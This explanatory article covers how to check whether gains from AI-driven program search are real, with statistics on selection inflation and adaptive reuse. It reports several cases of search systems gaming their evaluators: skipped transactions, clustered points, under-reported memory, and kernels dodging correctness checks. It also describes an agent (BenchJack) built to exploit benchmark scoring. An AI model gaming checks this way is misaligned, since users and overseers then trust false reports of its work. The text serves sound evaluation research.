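# Telling real from fake progress in AI-driven search and optimisation

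## How AI-driven search works and what counts as a real improvement

AI-driven search finds better programs, mathematical constructions, designs and materials by automated trial and selection. A language model proposes a candidate, and an evaluator, usually a piece of code, tests it and returns a score. The model then bases its next proposals on the candidates that scored best. The cycle can repeat thousands of times without human supervision. Google has used such a search to improve how its data centres assign jobs to machines, and its researchers have used one to beat published records in geometry and combinatorics. But the search optimises only the score, which can rise without a better result because of a lucky measurement, a close fit to the particular test cases, or a flaw in the evaluator. Even when a gain is real, a much simpler method might have achieved it.

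In transaction scheduling, a database has to order many transactions that read and write overlapping data. The order determines the makespan, the total time for the batch. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a study from IBM Research, tried three search methods on this problem, running each one forty times independently from the start. The evaluator tested each candidate on three workloads of 100 transactions and computed its score as 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan), so a shorter makespan earned a higher score. The best candidate from one method, AdaEvolve, scored 21,277, about four times the best earlier result, but it scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each workload.

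The evaluator's validity check tested only whether the returned list was a permutation of the transaction numbers in that same list, so a list with a single entry always passed. It never compared the list with the workload. Two of AdaEvolve's forty runs ended in this kind of scheduler. The top candidate from OpenEvolve, another of the methods, was a milder case. It completed two workloads, dropped about 45 of the 100 transactions in the third, and scored 4,973. Only EvoX's best program scheduled all 300 transactions, and it came last with 4,386 points. The leaderboard at forty runs therefore ranked the methods by how much of the work their best program skipped.

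Oved and colleagues note that papers in this field usually report one run per method and sometimes up to three. The one-transaction scheduler appeared in two of forty runs, so someone making three runs would have had roughly a 15% chance of seeing it.

### One turn of the search loop

The current form of the search loop dates from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. FunSearch paired a language model with an automatic evaluator that discarded the model's incorrect programs. It rewrote a single function of ten or twenty lines and needed millions of samples from the model. Its successor AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues presented in *AlphaEvolve* in May 2025, edits whole files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples. Within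 days, *OpenEvolve* (2025) announced an open-source version, and outside researchers have done much of their work with it and related systems.

The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator. The scheduling task comes from a Berkeley group, and Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, describe both parts. Their starting program put the transactions in random order. Their evaluator was a simulator from an earlier database paper, in which every read or write takes one unit of time. The user also marks which lines of the file the model may change, and everything outside the marks stays frozen. A turn then goes roughly as follows, by the accounts in *EvoRank* (2026), which uses AdaEvolve, and *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), which uses OpenEvolve:

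1. The search software draws a parent program from the archive, the store of earlier candidates, along with a few others as context.
2. It writes a prompt containing their source code and, depending on the system, their scores and feedback from the evaluator.
3. The language model answers with an edit, typically a few lines to take out and a few to put in.
4. The software applies the edit to the parent, which gives a new candidate.
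5. The evaluator runs the candidate, often in stages, so that a program with a syntax error fails before it costs anything.
6. If the candidate does well enough, it enters the archive and can become a parent itself.

Selection happens both when a program enters the archive and when the system chooses parents from it. OpenEvolve keeps a grid of cells for different kinds of program, and adds a new program only if its cell is empty or it scores strictly higher than the program already there, which it then replaces. Systems generally favour high-scoring programs when choosing parents. Most also split the archive into "islands", populations that develop separately and occasionally exchange their best programs, because a single population tends to settle early on one idea. FunSearch periodically empties the worst half of its islands and restarts each from a copy of a good program on a surviving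 island.

The search loop relies only on the evaluator, so a candidate that scores well through a flaw in it (an evaluator exploit) will have descendants like any other high scorer. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, re-examined the scheduling runs and found one in which the 69 highest-ranked distinct programs all used the same exploit. More than a third of that run's candidates had the same score as the exploit.

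### Three claims inside the word "improvement"

The claim that a search "improved" something can mean that the candidate is better on the target, that the search method is responsible for the gain, or that the result is new to the field. Evidence for one of these is often not evidence for the others.

An improvement found by AI search may be real and still not make the final product better than it would have been otherwise. AlphaEvolve proposed removing some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips. This improved the circuit, and the chip's designers confirmed that the change was correct. But Novikov and colleagues report that the ordinary synthesis tools used later in the design process independently found the same simplification, so the finished chip would probably have had it anyway.

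The circle-packing run in *OpenEvolve* is harder to interpret. The task was to fit 26 circles into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii. The starting program reached about 1.87, generation 10 reached 2.18 and generation 100 reached 2.32. The final program reached 2.634 by calling a standard numerical optimiser from a public library; Google had reported 2.635. Before that last jump, the user had changed the prompt to suggest optimisation techniques. The final packing is far better than the first, but it isn't a new result. The rising scores don't show how much of the gain came from the evolutionary loop, how much from the hint and how much from the library.

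In one version of the scheduling task, an OpenEvolve search started from random ordering and produced a scheduler that was useful but not new. It matched Shortest Makespan First, the best published method, which was a large gain for a user who had only the random scheduler. Cheng and colleagues think the published paper was probably in the model's training data. If so, the model recalled the method, and the result is also weaker evidence that the search works. AlphaEvolve's mathematical results also include both rediscoveries and new constructions. On more than fifty problems, starting from simple or random constructions, it rediscovered the best known construction in 75% of cases and beat it in 20%.

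A method can also be sound when its most celebrated candidate is worthless. In their second paper, Oved and colleagues compared AdaEvolve with independent sampling, which means asking the model for many unrelated schedulers and keeping the best. On raw scores, AdaEvolve led by a factor of 5.06. After they discarded schedulers that skip transactions and set the same limit on how much text the model could process for each method, the factor was 1.02. This lead is small, but its 95% interval, 1.01 to 1.04, excludes a tie. With another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, AdaEvolve's lead on this task was 25%, so the 1.02 figure is specific to the combination of task and model.

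Novelty alone is easy to achieve. The 21,277-point program was new in the sense that nobody had published a scheduler that does 1% of the job. FunSearch produced a stronger result on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points with no three in a line. It found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, and anyone can confirm that the set is both new and better by checking the points and comparing its size with the earlier record. Only an experiment with other methods can show whether the problem needed an evolutionary search.

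### Stating the target

Calling a result "better" is meaningful only if the target is stated. The target is what the user wants improved, across all the conditions in which the result will be used. A statement of the target must specify those conditions, what the result is compared with, and a budget.

Whether AI-driven search improves on existing methods can depend on the test conditions. Cheng and colleagues tested schedulers on five standard database workloads in two settings. In the online setting, the scheduler doesn't know in advance what each transaction will read and write, and can only predict which data will be popular. The best scheduler the search found in this setting only matched Shortest Makespan First. In the offline setting, where the whole batch is known beforehand, the search produced a scheduler that scored clearly higher than the human-designed one, averaging 4,239 over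 three runs against 2,725.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. In one task from the same Berkeley study, a program must spread the parts of a large AI model over many processors so that none is overloaded when the model runs. The starting program, a public implementation from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took 693 milliseconds to work out a placement. An unpublished implementation from a leading AI laboratory took 19.5 milliseconds, and the program produced by the search took 1.51. All three balanced the load about equally well. The new program is therefore about 460 times faster than its starting program and 13 times faster than the best code already in use. Both figures are correct, but a paper that reported only the larger one would mislead most readers.

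The budget sets two limits. The first is on the resources a candidate may use when it runs, and it is part of the target. In the online setting, for example, Cheng and colleagues allowed only schedulers whose running time grows in proportion to the number of transactions, and some candidates broke that limit. The second is on the resources the search may use to find the candidate, which affects whether the search method deserves credit.

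A full statement of the online scheduler's task might be to order every transaction in the batch, in time proportional to the size of the batch, with a shorter makespan than Shortest Makespan First on workloads like the five in the test. The evaluator in the IBM study did not check that every transaction was included.

### True gain and measurement error

With the target fixed, a little algebra separates what a search has achieved from what it appears to have achieved. Let T(x) be the true value of a program x on the target and S(x) its score, both in the same units. The measurement error is e(x) = S(x) − T(x). For a candidate c and a comparator r,

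S(c) − S(r) = [T(c) − T(r)] + [e(c) − e(r)]

The left side is the observed gain, and the right side is the true gain plus the change in measurement error. A simulator that adds the same fixed amount to every score misstates how good each program is but still compares them correctly, because the error cancels. If the error is larger for the candidate than for the program it replaces, the observed gain overstates the true gain.

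In the scheduling case, the observed gain of AdaEvolve's winner over EvoX's is 21,277 − 4,386 = 16,891. AdaEvolve's scheduler skips 99% of the work. If we treat it as worth nothing, and EvoX's legitimate score of 4,386 as free of error, the true gain is −4,386 and the change in error is +21,277. A user who switched would replace a working scheduler with a useless one, even though the measured gain would be the largest in the history of the task.

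This is worse in search than in ordinary measurement because the loop selects on S. Of two candidates with equal true value, it keeps the one with the more favourable error, and it repeats this at every turn. The error has three main sources.

A program can score well partly by chance. The scheduling evaluator draws a random workload at each evaluation, so the same program gets a different score each time, and Oved and colleagues re-scored the best program of each run for that reason. On average, this noise doesn't raise the score of a program chosen in advance, but it does raise the score of the highest scorer among thousands, because a high score is partly a sign of good luck. Selection inflation is the part of a winner's score that comes from choosing the highest of many imperfect measurements.

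Another problem is overfitting to the test cases. The Berkeley group evolved rules for running jobs on cheap cloud machines that the provider can reclaim at any time. When the evaluator used a single pattern of machine availability, the resulting rules did worse on unseen workloads. Using a more varied set of cases reduced the problem. Overfitting can happen even when every measurement is correct, because a few cases may not represent the whole range.

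Flaws in the evaluator itself, such as the missing check on the number of transactions, can also inflate results without producing absurd numbers. *Vulcan* (2025) describes a search for rules that decide which items a computer's cache should discard. After fifty iterations, the evaluator scored the new rules 3% to 5.1% better than the plain rule of discarding the oldest item first. Part of that improvement came from programs that stored extra bookkeeping data on each item and under-reported how much. A partly real gain of 4% is more dangerous than a score four times the previous record, because it looks like an ordinary good result and is less likely to raise suspicion.

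### The kinds of check

The available checks each bear on one of these errors or one of the claims, and the scheduler can illustrate most of them.

- Scoring the winner again on fresh random workloads gives a figure free of the luck that helped it to win.
- A sanity check is a cheap test that any real improvement must pass, such as counting the transactions in the schedule, so that failing it is disqualifying and passing it proves little.
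- A held-out test uses cases or conditions whose results never influence the search, and it measures transfer, the persistence of a gain from the conditions used in the search to held-out ones.
- A robustness test alters something that should not matter to the target, for instance the numbering of the transactions, to see whether the gain survives.
- A cross-check metric is a second measure of the target, with different sources of error, that the search does not optimise; throughput on a real database could play this part beside simulated makespan.
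- A baseline is a simpler method with the same information and budget, and the distance between it and the search is what the search can claim credit for.
- Removing parts of the search one at a time shows which of them produced the gain, while a look through the literature may show that somebody had the result already.
- Inspection means that a person reads the winning program and the log of how the search arrived at it.
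- Outside confirmation comes from a proof, an experiment or use in earnest, as when Google installed AlphaEvolve's job-assignment rule across its data centres and measured an average recovery of 0.7% of its computing resources.

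## Gains that come from picking the best of many

Suppose that a search loop produces 1,000 candidates, none of them better than the starting program. The evaluator's only flaw is noise, which gives repeated scores for the same program a standard deviation of 2%. On average, the highest of the 1,000 scores will be about 6.5% above the starting program's true value, so anyone who reports that score as the result is claiming an improvement that doesn't exist.

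To derive the figure, let k candidates have the same true value, and let each score be that value plus independent normal noise with standard deviation s. The highest score stays below a given level only if all k scores do. The probability that the winner's excess is less than z standard deviations is therefore

P(excess < z·s) = Φ(z)^k

where Φ(z) is the probability that one normal draw falls below z. A single program has only about one chance in 740 of scoring more than three standard deviations too high. With 1,000 programs, the chance that at least one does so is 74%. Averaging over the whole distribution gives the winner's expected excess, which is the selection inflation in this simple case.

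| Equally good candidates | Winner's expected excess | With 2% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85s | 1.7% |
| 10 | 1.54s | 3.1% |
| 100 | 2.51s | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24s | 6.5% |

The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates, k. TraderMath's lesson *How Many Trials Stand Behind a Result* gives the approximation s√(2 ln k), which is slightly too high. Going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 adds only about 0.6s. Someone who tries ten variants by hand already gets nearly half the excess of a search with 1,000.

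Real scores depart from these assumptions in ways that can make the excess larger or smaller. Noise that produces occasional extreme values makes it larger. If every candidate runs on the same random workloads, the excess is smaller because an easy batch raises all the scores together and gives no candidate an advantage. A correlation of 0.75 between the scores of any two candidates halves the excess.

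Lucky scores can also misdirect the search. In OpenEvolve's archive, a mediocre program with one lucky score can keep a better program with an ordinary score out of the same cell.

### The optimizer's curse and shrinkage

The same effect occurs in decision analysis when people choose between projects by estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who takes such estimates at face value and picks the project with the highest one should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is right on average.

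The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then often chosen for its true value. Smith and Winkler (2007) measured this effect for three options, correcting a simulation error that a reader had found in their original paper. They expressed both the disappointment and the gap between true values in standard deviations of the noise. The expected disappointment is 0.85 with no gap and 0.54 with a gap of one, where the original paper gave 0.22. With a gap of two, it falls to 0.21, and the decision-maker picks the right option 92% of the time but still overestimates its value on average.

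Their remedy is to shrink each estimate toward what one would have expected before measuring. Suppose the true gains of candidates follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the noise has standard deviation s. The best estimate of a candidate's true gain, given its observed gain, is

estimate = m + w × (observed gain − m), with w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The weight w is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. If m = 0 and the standard deviations are 2% for noise and 1% for true gains, then w = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The scores of 1,000 candidates have a standard deviation of √5, or 2.24%, so the winner should show an observed gain of about 7.2%. Shrinkage cuts this to 1.4%, which is also the winner's true gain on average. About four-fifths of the observed gain is therefore selection inflation.

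Shrinkage changes the winner's estimated gain but not the ranking if all scores are equally noisy, but it can change which candidate wins if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose true gains have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2%. A score of +8% on a quick test with 4% noise then shrinks to 1.6%, while a score of +5% on a longer test with 1% noise shrinks to 4%, so the second candidate is the better choice.

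The prior can be estimated from the options being compared. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the options provide information about how widely true values vary. For a search, one could score a single program many times to measure the noise, then subtract the noise variance from the variance of all the candidates' scores. In the example this gives 5 − 4 = 1, the correct value for τ². Researchers are still developing such statistical methods for experiments in industry. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) apply one to A/B tests, the randomised trials companies use to choose between versions of a product.

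Shrinkage works better for a stream of small, similar improvements than for a rare breakthrough. With w = 0.2, the formula would reduce a real gain of 20% to an estimate of 4%. A user who suspects that a candidate is exceptional is better off measuring it again.

### What a fresh measurement repairs

Scoring the winner again on fresh data removes the inflation without requiring a prior. The noise in the new measurement is independent of the choice, so the new score is right on average, and the 6.5% gain in the opening example drops to about zero. A single new score still has a standard deviation of 2%, but averaging 25 of them reduces this to 0.4%.

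The final measurement has to come after the final choice. If the user scores the top ten candidates 25 times each and then picks the best average, that choice inflates the winner's score again, though by less. With ten equally good candidates, the winner's average is expected to exceed its true score by 1.54 × 0.4%, or about 0.6%.

Rerunning a program on the same test cases averages out random variation in timing, but a program that happens to suit those cases will still score too well. New cases from the same source deal with both problems. They don't help with a flaw in the evaluator, because the scheduler that ran one transaction in a hundred would look just as good on any new workload. An accurate score for the winner also doesn't show that the search chose well, since a better candidate may have had an unlucky score and disappeared from the archive hundreds of turns earlier.

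### A correction for the number of trials

Sometimes no fresh data is available, as when an investment researcher has already tested a trading strategy on all past prices and has to wait for new ones. Such tests, called backtests, are usually summarised by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, Bailey and Lopez de Prado (2014) point out that analysts can now backtest millions of strategies, and that a high ratio means little unless we know how many they tried. Their correction compares the winning ratio with the best one expected from the same number of worthless strategies.

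If N independent strategies have no merit and their measured ratios have variance V, the best of them should reach about

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))]

Here γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The expression in brackets approximates the quantity in the table above. For N = 100 it equals 2.53, while the exact value is 2.51.

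*Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a tutorial with code, works through an example in which the best of 100 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days. The 100 ratios have a variance of 0.5, or a standard deviation of 0.71, so the threshold SR₀ is 0.71 × 2.53 = 1.79. The best strategy exceeds this threshold by 0.71. Its returns include occasional heavy losses, which raise the standard error of its ratio from about 0.45 to 0.56. The lead is therefore 1.28 standard errors, and the deflated Sharpe ratio is Φ(1.28) = 0.90.

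The tutorial describes this as a 90% chance that the strategy makes money. Strictly, it means that a strategy with a true ratio of 1.79 would produce a backtest below 2.5 about 90% of the time, which falls short of the usual 95% standard. The evidence is doubtful only because of the number of trials. If the researcher had tried only this strategy, the backtest would have been compared with zero. It would have been 4.5 standard errors above that, a result with odds of about three in a million if the true ratio were zero.

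Bailey, Borwein and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that a researcher with five years of daily data should try no more than 45 variations of a strategy. Over five years, the annual Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy has a standard error of about 0.45. The best of 45 such strategies should score about 2.2 standard errors above zero, which is a Sharpe ratio of about 1, high enough to attract investors.

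The user of an AI search can make the same comparison with ordinary scores and a full count of trials, including failed runs, earlier prompts and every discarded candidate. Near-copies count for less than unrelated programs, so analysts in finance group similar strategies and count the groups. Most candidates in an evolutionary search are edits of one another, so the effective number of trials can be far below the number of evaluations, though counting every evaluation is the cautious choice.

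### When scores steer later proposals

In a search loop, each proposal depends on earlier scores, which violates the assumption above that someone could have written down the candidates before seeing any scores. If the test cases stay the same, the programs gradually absorb information about those cases. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse.

The theory comes largely from machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. If the organiser scores k classifiers, all fixed in advance, on n hidden labels, the largest error among the scores grows only with √(log k / n). With 4,000 labels and 1,000 classifiers, there is a 95% probability that every score is within 3.6 percentage points of the classifier's true accuracy. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed that the error can grow with √(k/n) when entrants use earlier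 scores to choose later submissions.

An entrant with no skill at the task can get a high leaderboard score by submitting random guesses, keeping those that did at least as well as chance, and combining them by majority vote. On average, the kept guesses agree with slightly more than half of the hidden labels used for scoring, and voting adds up these slight advantages. In one experiment, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 labels. The combined answer scored far better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

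Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, proposed a way to keep using one set of test data safely. The analyst works freely on a training set, and software stands between the analyst and a separate holdout set:

1. The analyst asks for the average performance of some model or rule.
2. The software computes the average on both sets.
3. If the two agree to within a tolerance, to which the software adds a little random noise, it returns the training figure. The analyst learns only that the holdout set agrees.
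4. If they disagree, it returns the holdout figure with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise keeps any answer from depending much on a single case. Only disagreements use up the budget, so an analyst who rarely overfits can ask a great many questions.

Blum and Hardt's own mechanism, the Ladder, is simpler and uses no noise. It keeps track of the best result so far, expressed as a loss, so that lower is better:

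1. The best loss starts at infinity.
2. When a new entry arrives, the organiser computes its loss on the test set.
3. If this beats the best loss by more than a fixed margin, the organiser rounds it to a multiple of the margin, publishes it and records it as the new best.
4. Otherwise the organiser publishes the old best again, and the entrant learns nothing about how close the attempt came.

Losses run from 0 to 1, so with a margin of 0.01 the best score can improve only about a hundred times, however many entries arrive, which limits what anyone can learn about the labels. With k entries and n test cases, the error grows at most with (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), compared with √k for a leaderboard that publishes every score. The guarantee covers only the best result so far, and the mechanism gives no estimate for the other entries. A good margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also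 give a version that compares the new entry with the old best case by case and requires a lead of one standard error. They describe this test as a heuristic because it doesn't account for repeated testing or for entries that adapt to earlier results.

Anyone with several accounts can get around the limit because each account receives its own answers. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Running a search several times on the same test cases creates much the same problem if the user compares the results and adjusts the prompt between runs.

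Both mechanisms have a drawback in a search loop. Language models improve programs partly by reading detailed feedback, such as error messages and the score on each case, and the Ladder would withhold most of it. A reasonable compromise is to give the model full feedback on one set of cases and apply one of the mechanisms to a second set, which the user consults to check whether the gains also appear there.

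### How much a score can guarantee

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, puts a number on the cost of feedback. The setting is a search that scores each candidate on the same N test cases, drawn independently from the conditions of use. Let B be the range of possible scores on one case, β the acceptable risk of error, and k now the total number of bits of feedback that the search receives. A yes-or-no answer is one bit. With probability at least 1 − β, no candidate's measured score exceeds its true value by more than

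r = B √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) )

The proof uses a tree of all possible search histories. The search's random choices can be fixed beforehand, so its path depends only on the feedback, and k bits of feedback allow at most 2^k different histories. The tree therefore contains at most 2^(k+1) programs, which could all be listed before any test cases are drawn. For a program fixed in advance, the chance that its average score is too high by more than r is at most exp(−2Nr²/B²), by Hoeffding's inequality. Setting this bound to β/2^(k+1) for each program keeps the total risk below β, and solving for r gives the formula. The argument doesn't depend on how clever the search is or on its goal.

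Gallego applies the bound to a search of ten rounds with three test configurations and β = 0.05. If the only feedback is whether each candidate beats the current best, k is 10 bits and r is about 1.33B. The possible error is larger than the whole range of scores, so the bound guarantees nothing about the true score. Guaranteeing an error of at most a tenth of the range would take about 530 test configurations. The search in Gallego's experiments returned a detailed number for each configuration, 1,920 bits in all, which raises the requirement to about 67,000.

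Much of the trouble in the first case comes from having only three configurations. Even for a single program fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would allow an error of 0.71B with three configurations, and would require 150 to reduce the error to a tenth of the range B. Ten bits of feedback multiply that requirement by about three and a half, and the rich feedback multiplies it by more than 400.

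A bound of this kind could be too pessimistic, so Gallego also constructs a search that comes within a constant factor of it. The construction assumes that a program can identify which of m equally likely groups a test case belongs to, and can do better than usual on some groups and correspondingly worse on others. For each pair of groups, the search tests whether a program that does better on one and worse on the other beats a neutral program. The one-bit result shows which group has, by chance, more cases in the test set. The final program does better on the more common group in every pair.

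On new cases, the selected program's gains and losses cancel exactly, so its true value equals that of the neutral program. Its test-set score exceeds that value by at least (σ/8)√(m/N) on average, where σ is the size of the advantage in a favoured group, m is the number of groups and N is the number of test cases. With 48 test cases, 12 groups and the largest possible σ, six bits of feedback are enough to inflate the score by at least 3 points out of 100 on average. In Gallego's simulation, the inflation was 14 points.

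### Whether reuse misleads in practice

Machine-learning benchmarks have shown less overfitting than theory would suggest. Blum and Hardt found little in a Kaggle competition on photo quality, in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions. The leading entries even did slightly worse on the 3,600 public test cases than on the 8,400 private ones, though the difference was within the range of chance.

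Larger studies followed. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image benchmarks by repeating the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one, and by a wider margin. If the progress had come from years of tuning to the old test sets, the later models should have lost their lead. The researchers attributed the drop in accuracy to slightly harder images in the new sets. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and final results in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

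Blum and Hardt's explanation is that people who use the test set only to check whether their latest attempt is well above their previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves. A bound also describes only the worst case, so one too loose to guarantee anything is not evidence that a gain is false. For example, Kaggle published scores to five decimal places, or about 17 bits each. By Gallego's formula, the 1,785 scores in the photo competition could have been wrong by 1.7 times their whole range, but they were roughly right.

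Moritz Hardt, who worked on the reusable holdout, the Ladder and the Kaggle study, has since studied other ways benchmarks go wrong. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) showed that one family of language models can appear better than another because its developers trained it more on the kind of task in the benchmark. This can happen even if no one has seen the test questions. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a profile that accompanied his new book, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", meaning that they drove progress despite being badly flawed.

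The reassuring results don't carry over easily to program search. The Kaggle entrants had separate training data and used the leaderboard mainly to check their work. A search loop often uses the same cases to guide the search and to check the result, so its score is closer to a training score than a test score. The loop also tends to accept any improvement, however small, while under the Ladder an improvement counts only if it exceeds a margin. Chance also affects scores more when an evaluator has three cases than when a competition has thousands.

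Unlike an image classifier, which receives only pixels, a program usually receives the problem size and other settings as inputs, so a single conditional statement can make it treat the tested settings differently. Gallego's one-bit search relies on such branches, and language models write them without being told to cheat. In Gallego's experiments with code for graphics processors, 16 of 53 winning programs did not carry their gains over to a setting outside the search, and these branches were the most common cause.

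Another of Gallego's theorems shows that average inflation is at most 2σL√(p/N) when a program can single out at most L exact settings, no setting has a probability above p, and there are N test cases. This gives no protection to a cryptographic routine whose test settings come from a short public list of standard moduli, because a few branches cover the list. If the test instead varies the problem size over some 100,000 equally likely values, then with 2,048 test cases and 128 branches the average inflation can't exceed 0.018σ, about an eighth of what Gallego's simulation produced when the program could name every group. The theorem covers only programs that check for exact values. In simulation, programs that sorted sizes into ranges recovered most of the inflation.

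## Flaws in the evaluator and the sanity checks that expose them

An evaluator exploit is a candidate that scores well through a flaw in the evaluator, without doing the task as intended. Unlike a lucky score, its score repeats when the candidate is measured again, because the flaw is present every time the evaluator runs. The score may also hold up on new test cases, where an overfitted candidate's score would drop.

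| Source of the gain | Same cases, scored again | New cases, same evaluator | New cases, flaw repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears |
| Overfitting | Remains | Shrinks or disappears | Shrinks or disappears |
| Evaluator exploit | Remains | Usually remains | Shrinks or disappears |
| Real improvement | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Researchers can tell an exploit from a real improvement only with a repaired evaluator, and they must know about a flaw before they can repair it. Sanity checks can reveal a flaw with little effort.

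### What the formal definition covers

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, researchers call this problem reward hacking. It is older than language models: an evolved electronic circuit once picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, mention that case and propose the first formal definition. In the terms of a program search, a score S and a target T are hackable over a set of candidates if the set contains two candidates a and b with

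S(a) < S(b) and T(a) > T(b)

Moving from a to b then raises the score and makes the result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because the robot earns more for the attic alone than for the other two rooms together, though those are worth more. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but safe, because no choice of rooms earns more than another while being worth less. It stops being safe if the robot may choose at random. Tossing a coin to decide whether to clean the attic earns 0.5 on average and is worth 0.5, while cleaning only the kitchen earns nothing and is worth 1.

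Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens generally. When all randomised behaviours are allowed, a reward is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the target does, or if one of the two gives every behaviour the same score. Almost any practical evaluator is therefore hackable. They call the definition conservative because it counts a reward as hackable if a harmful step exists, whether or not the optimiser will take it.

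This definition leaves out much of what a user of AI search needs to know. It describes a score and a target, so it doesn't classify a particular winner. It treats trivial and disastrous reversals alike, and it includes reversals caused by overfitting as well as those caused by a flaw. It also doesn't cover exaggeration. If a rule that is truly 1% better scores 5% better because of an accounting error, the two programs are still in the right order, but the reported gain is five times the true gain.

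*Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticises the definition as too restrictive and proposes another. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the new definition formally: the reward must correlate with the target under some reference behaviour, and hacking occurs if the behaviour that maximises the reward is worse on the target than the reference. If the reference is the starting program, a search counts as hacking only if its winner is worse on the target than the program it started from, so the 1% gain reported as 5% would not count.

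### Three exploits and how people found them

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and found that the choice of evaluator strongly affected the results. One problem was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. The first evaluator treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. Terence Tao, a co-author, wrote on his blog in November 2025 that AlphaEvolve promptly placed many of the corners in almost the same spot. If four points lie within a trillionth of a unit of each other, their distances from any other point differ by at most a trillionth, so a test with a tolerance of a billionth treats them as equal. Plotting the points reveals the clustering, which can't be seen from the score.

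The measured gain of 3% to 5.1% for the cache rules in *Vulcan* was partly false because the simulator relied on each rule to declare how much bookkeeping data it stored per object. This data takes up space in the cache. Several rules, including the best one, declared 16 bytes per object but used up to 40. The simulator therefore admitted more objects than the cache could hold, which raised the hit rate.

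The researchers found this by reading the code. According to the paper's appendix, all fifty rules under-reported their data, which looks more like a common omission than a discovery by the search. The evaluator rewarded the omission, so selection did not remove it. After the researchers corrected the rules by hand, the best one still beat the oldest-first rule by 1.2% to 13.66%, according to the main text. The search had evidently found a real improvement too, though the two ranges aren't enough to determine how much of the original gain was false.

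The best-known public failure of this kind is the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary search for faster kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on graphics processors. The Tokyo company Sakana AI announced it in February 2025 and claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over standard code. Within days, outside programmers reran some of the published kernels and found that at least one was slower than the code it was meant to replace. Sakana then acknowledged that the search had found a flaw in how the evaluator handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Outsiders found the mistake quickly because Sakana had published the code, but Sakana could have found it first by timing the winning kernels in a separate program.

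### Testing the evaluator before the search

The easiest sanity check is to submit something that does no work and look at its score. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports on an audit that took this idea further. The team built an agent to attack the scoring of eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents. Without solving a single task, it scored 100%, or close to it, on six of them, about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer.

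*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the team's audit to ten benchmarks using BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to map a benchmark's scoring code, look for eight kinds of flaw and build a working exploit. BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, this time including OSWorld, and reported 219 distinct flaws. The exploits most often succeeded because the submission and the evaluator shared an environment, or because the evaluator relied on output that the submission could change. In other cases, the agent could access the correct answers, or a crash during scoring did not count as a failure.

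These submissions did no useful work, but most of them interfered with the scoring. An empty response is a weaker test, but anyone can run it. Wang and colleagues include it in a checklist for benchmark designers: if an empty response scores above zero on any task, that task's scoring is flawed. In a search for better programs, the equivalents are an empty schedule, a function that returns its input unchanged, or an output filled with zeros. Another useful check is to enter an exact copy of the starting program as a new candidate, which should show no gain beyond noise.

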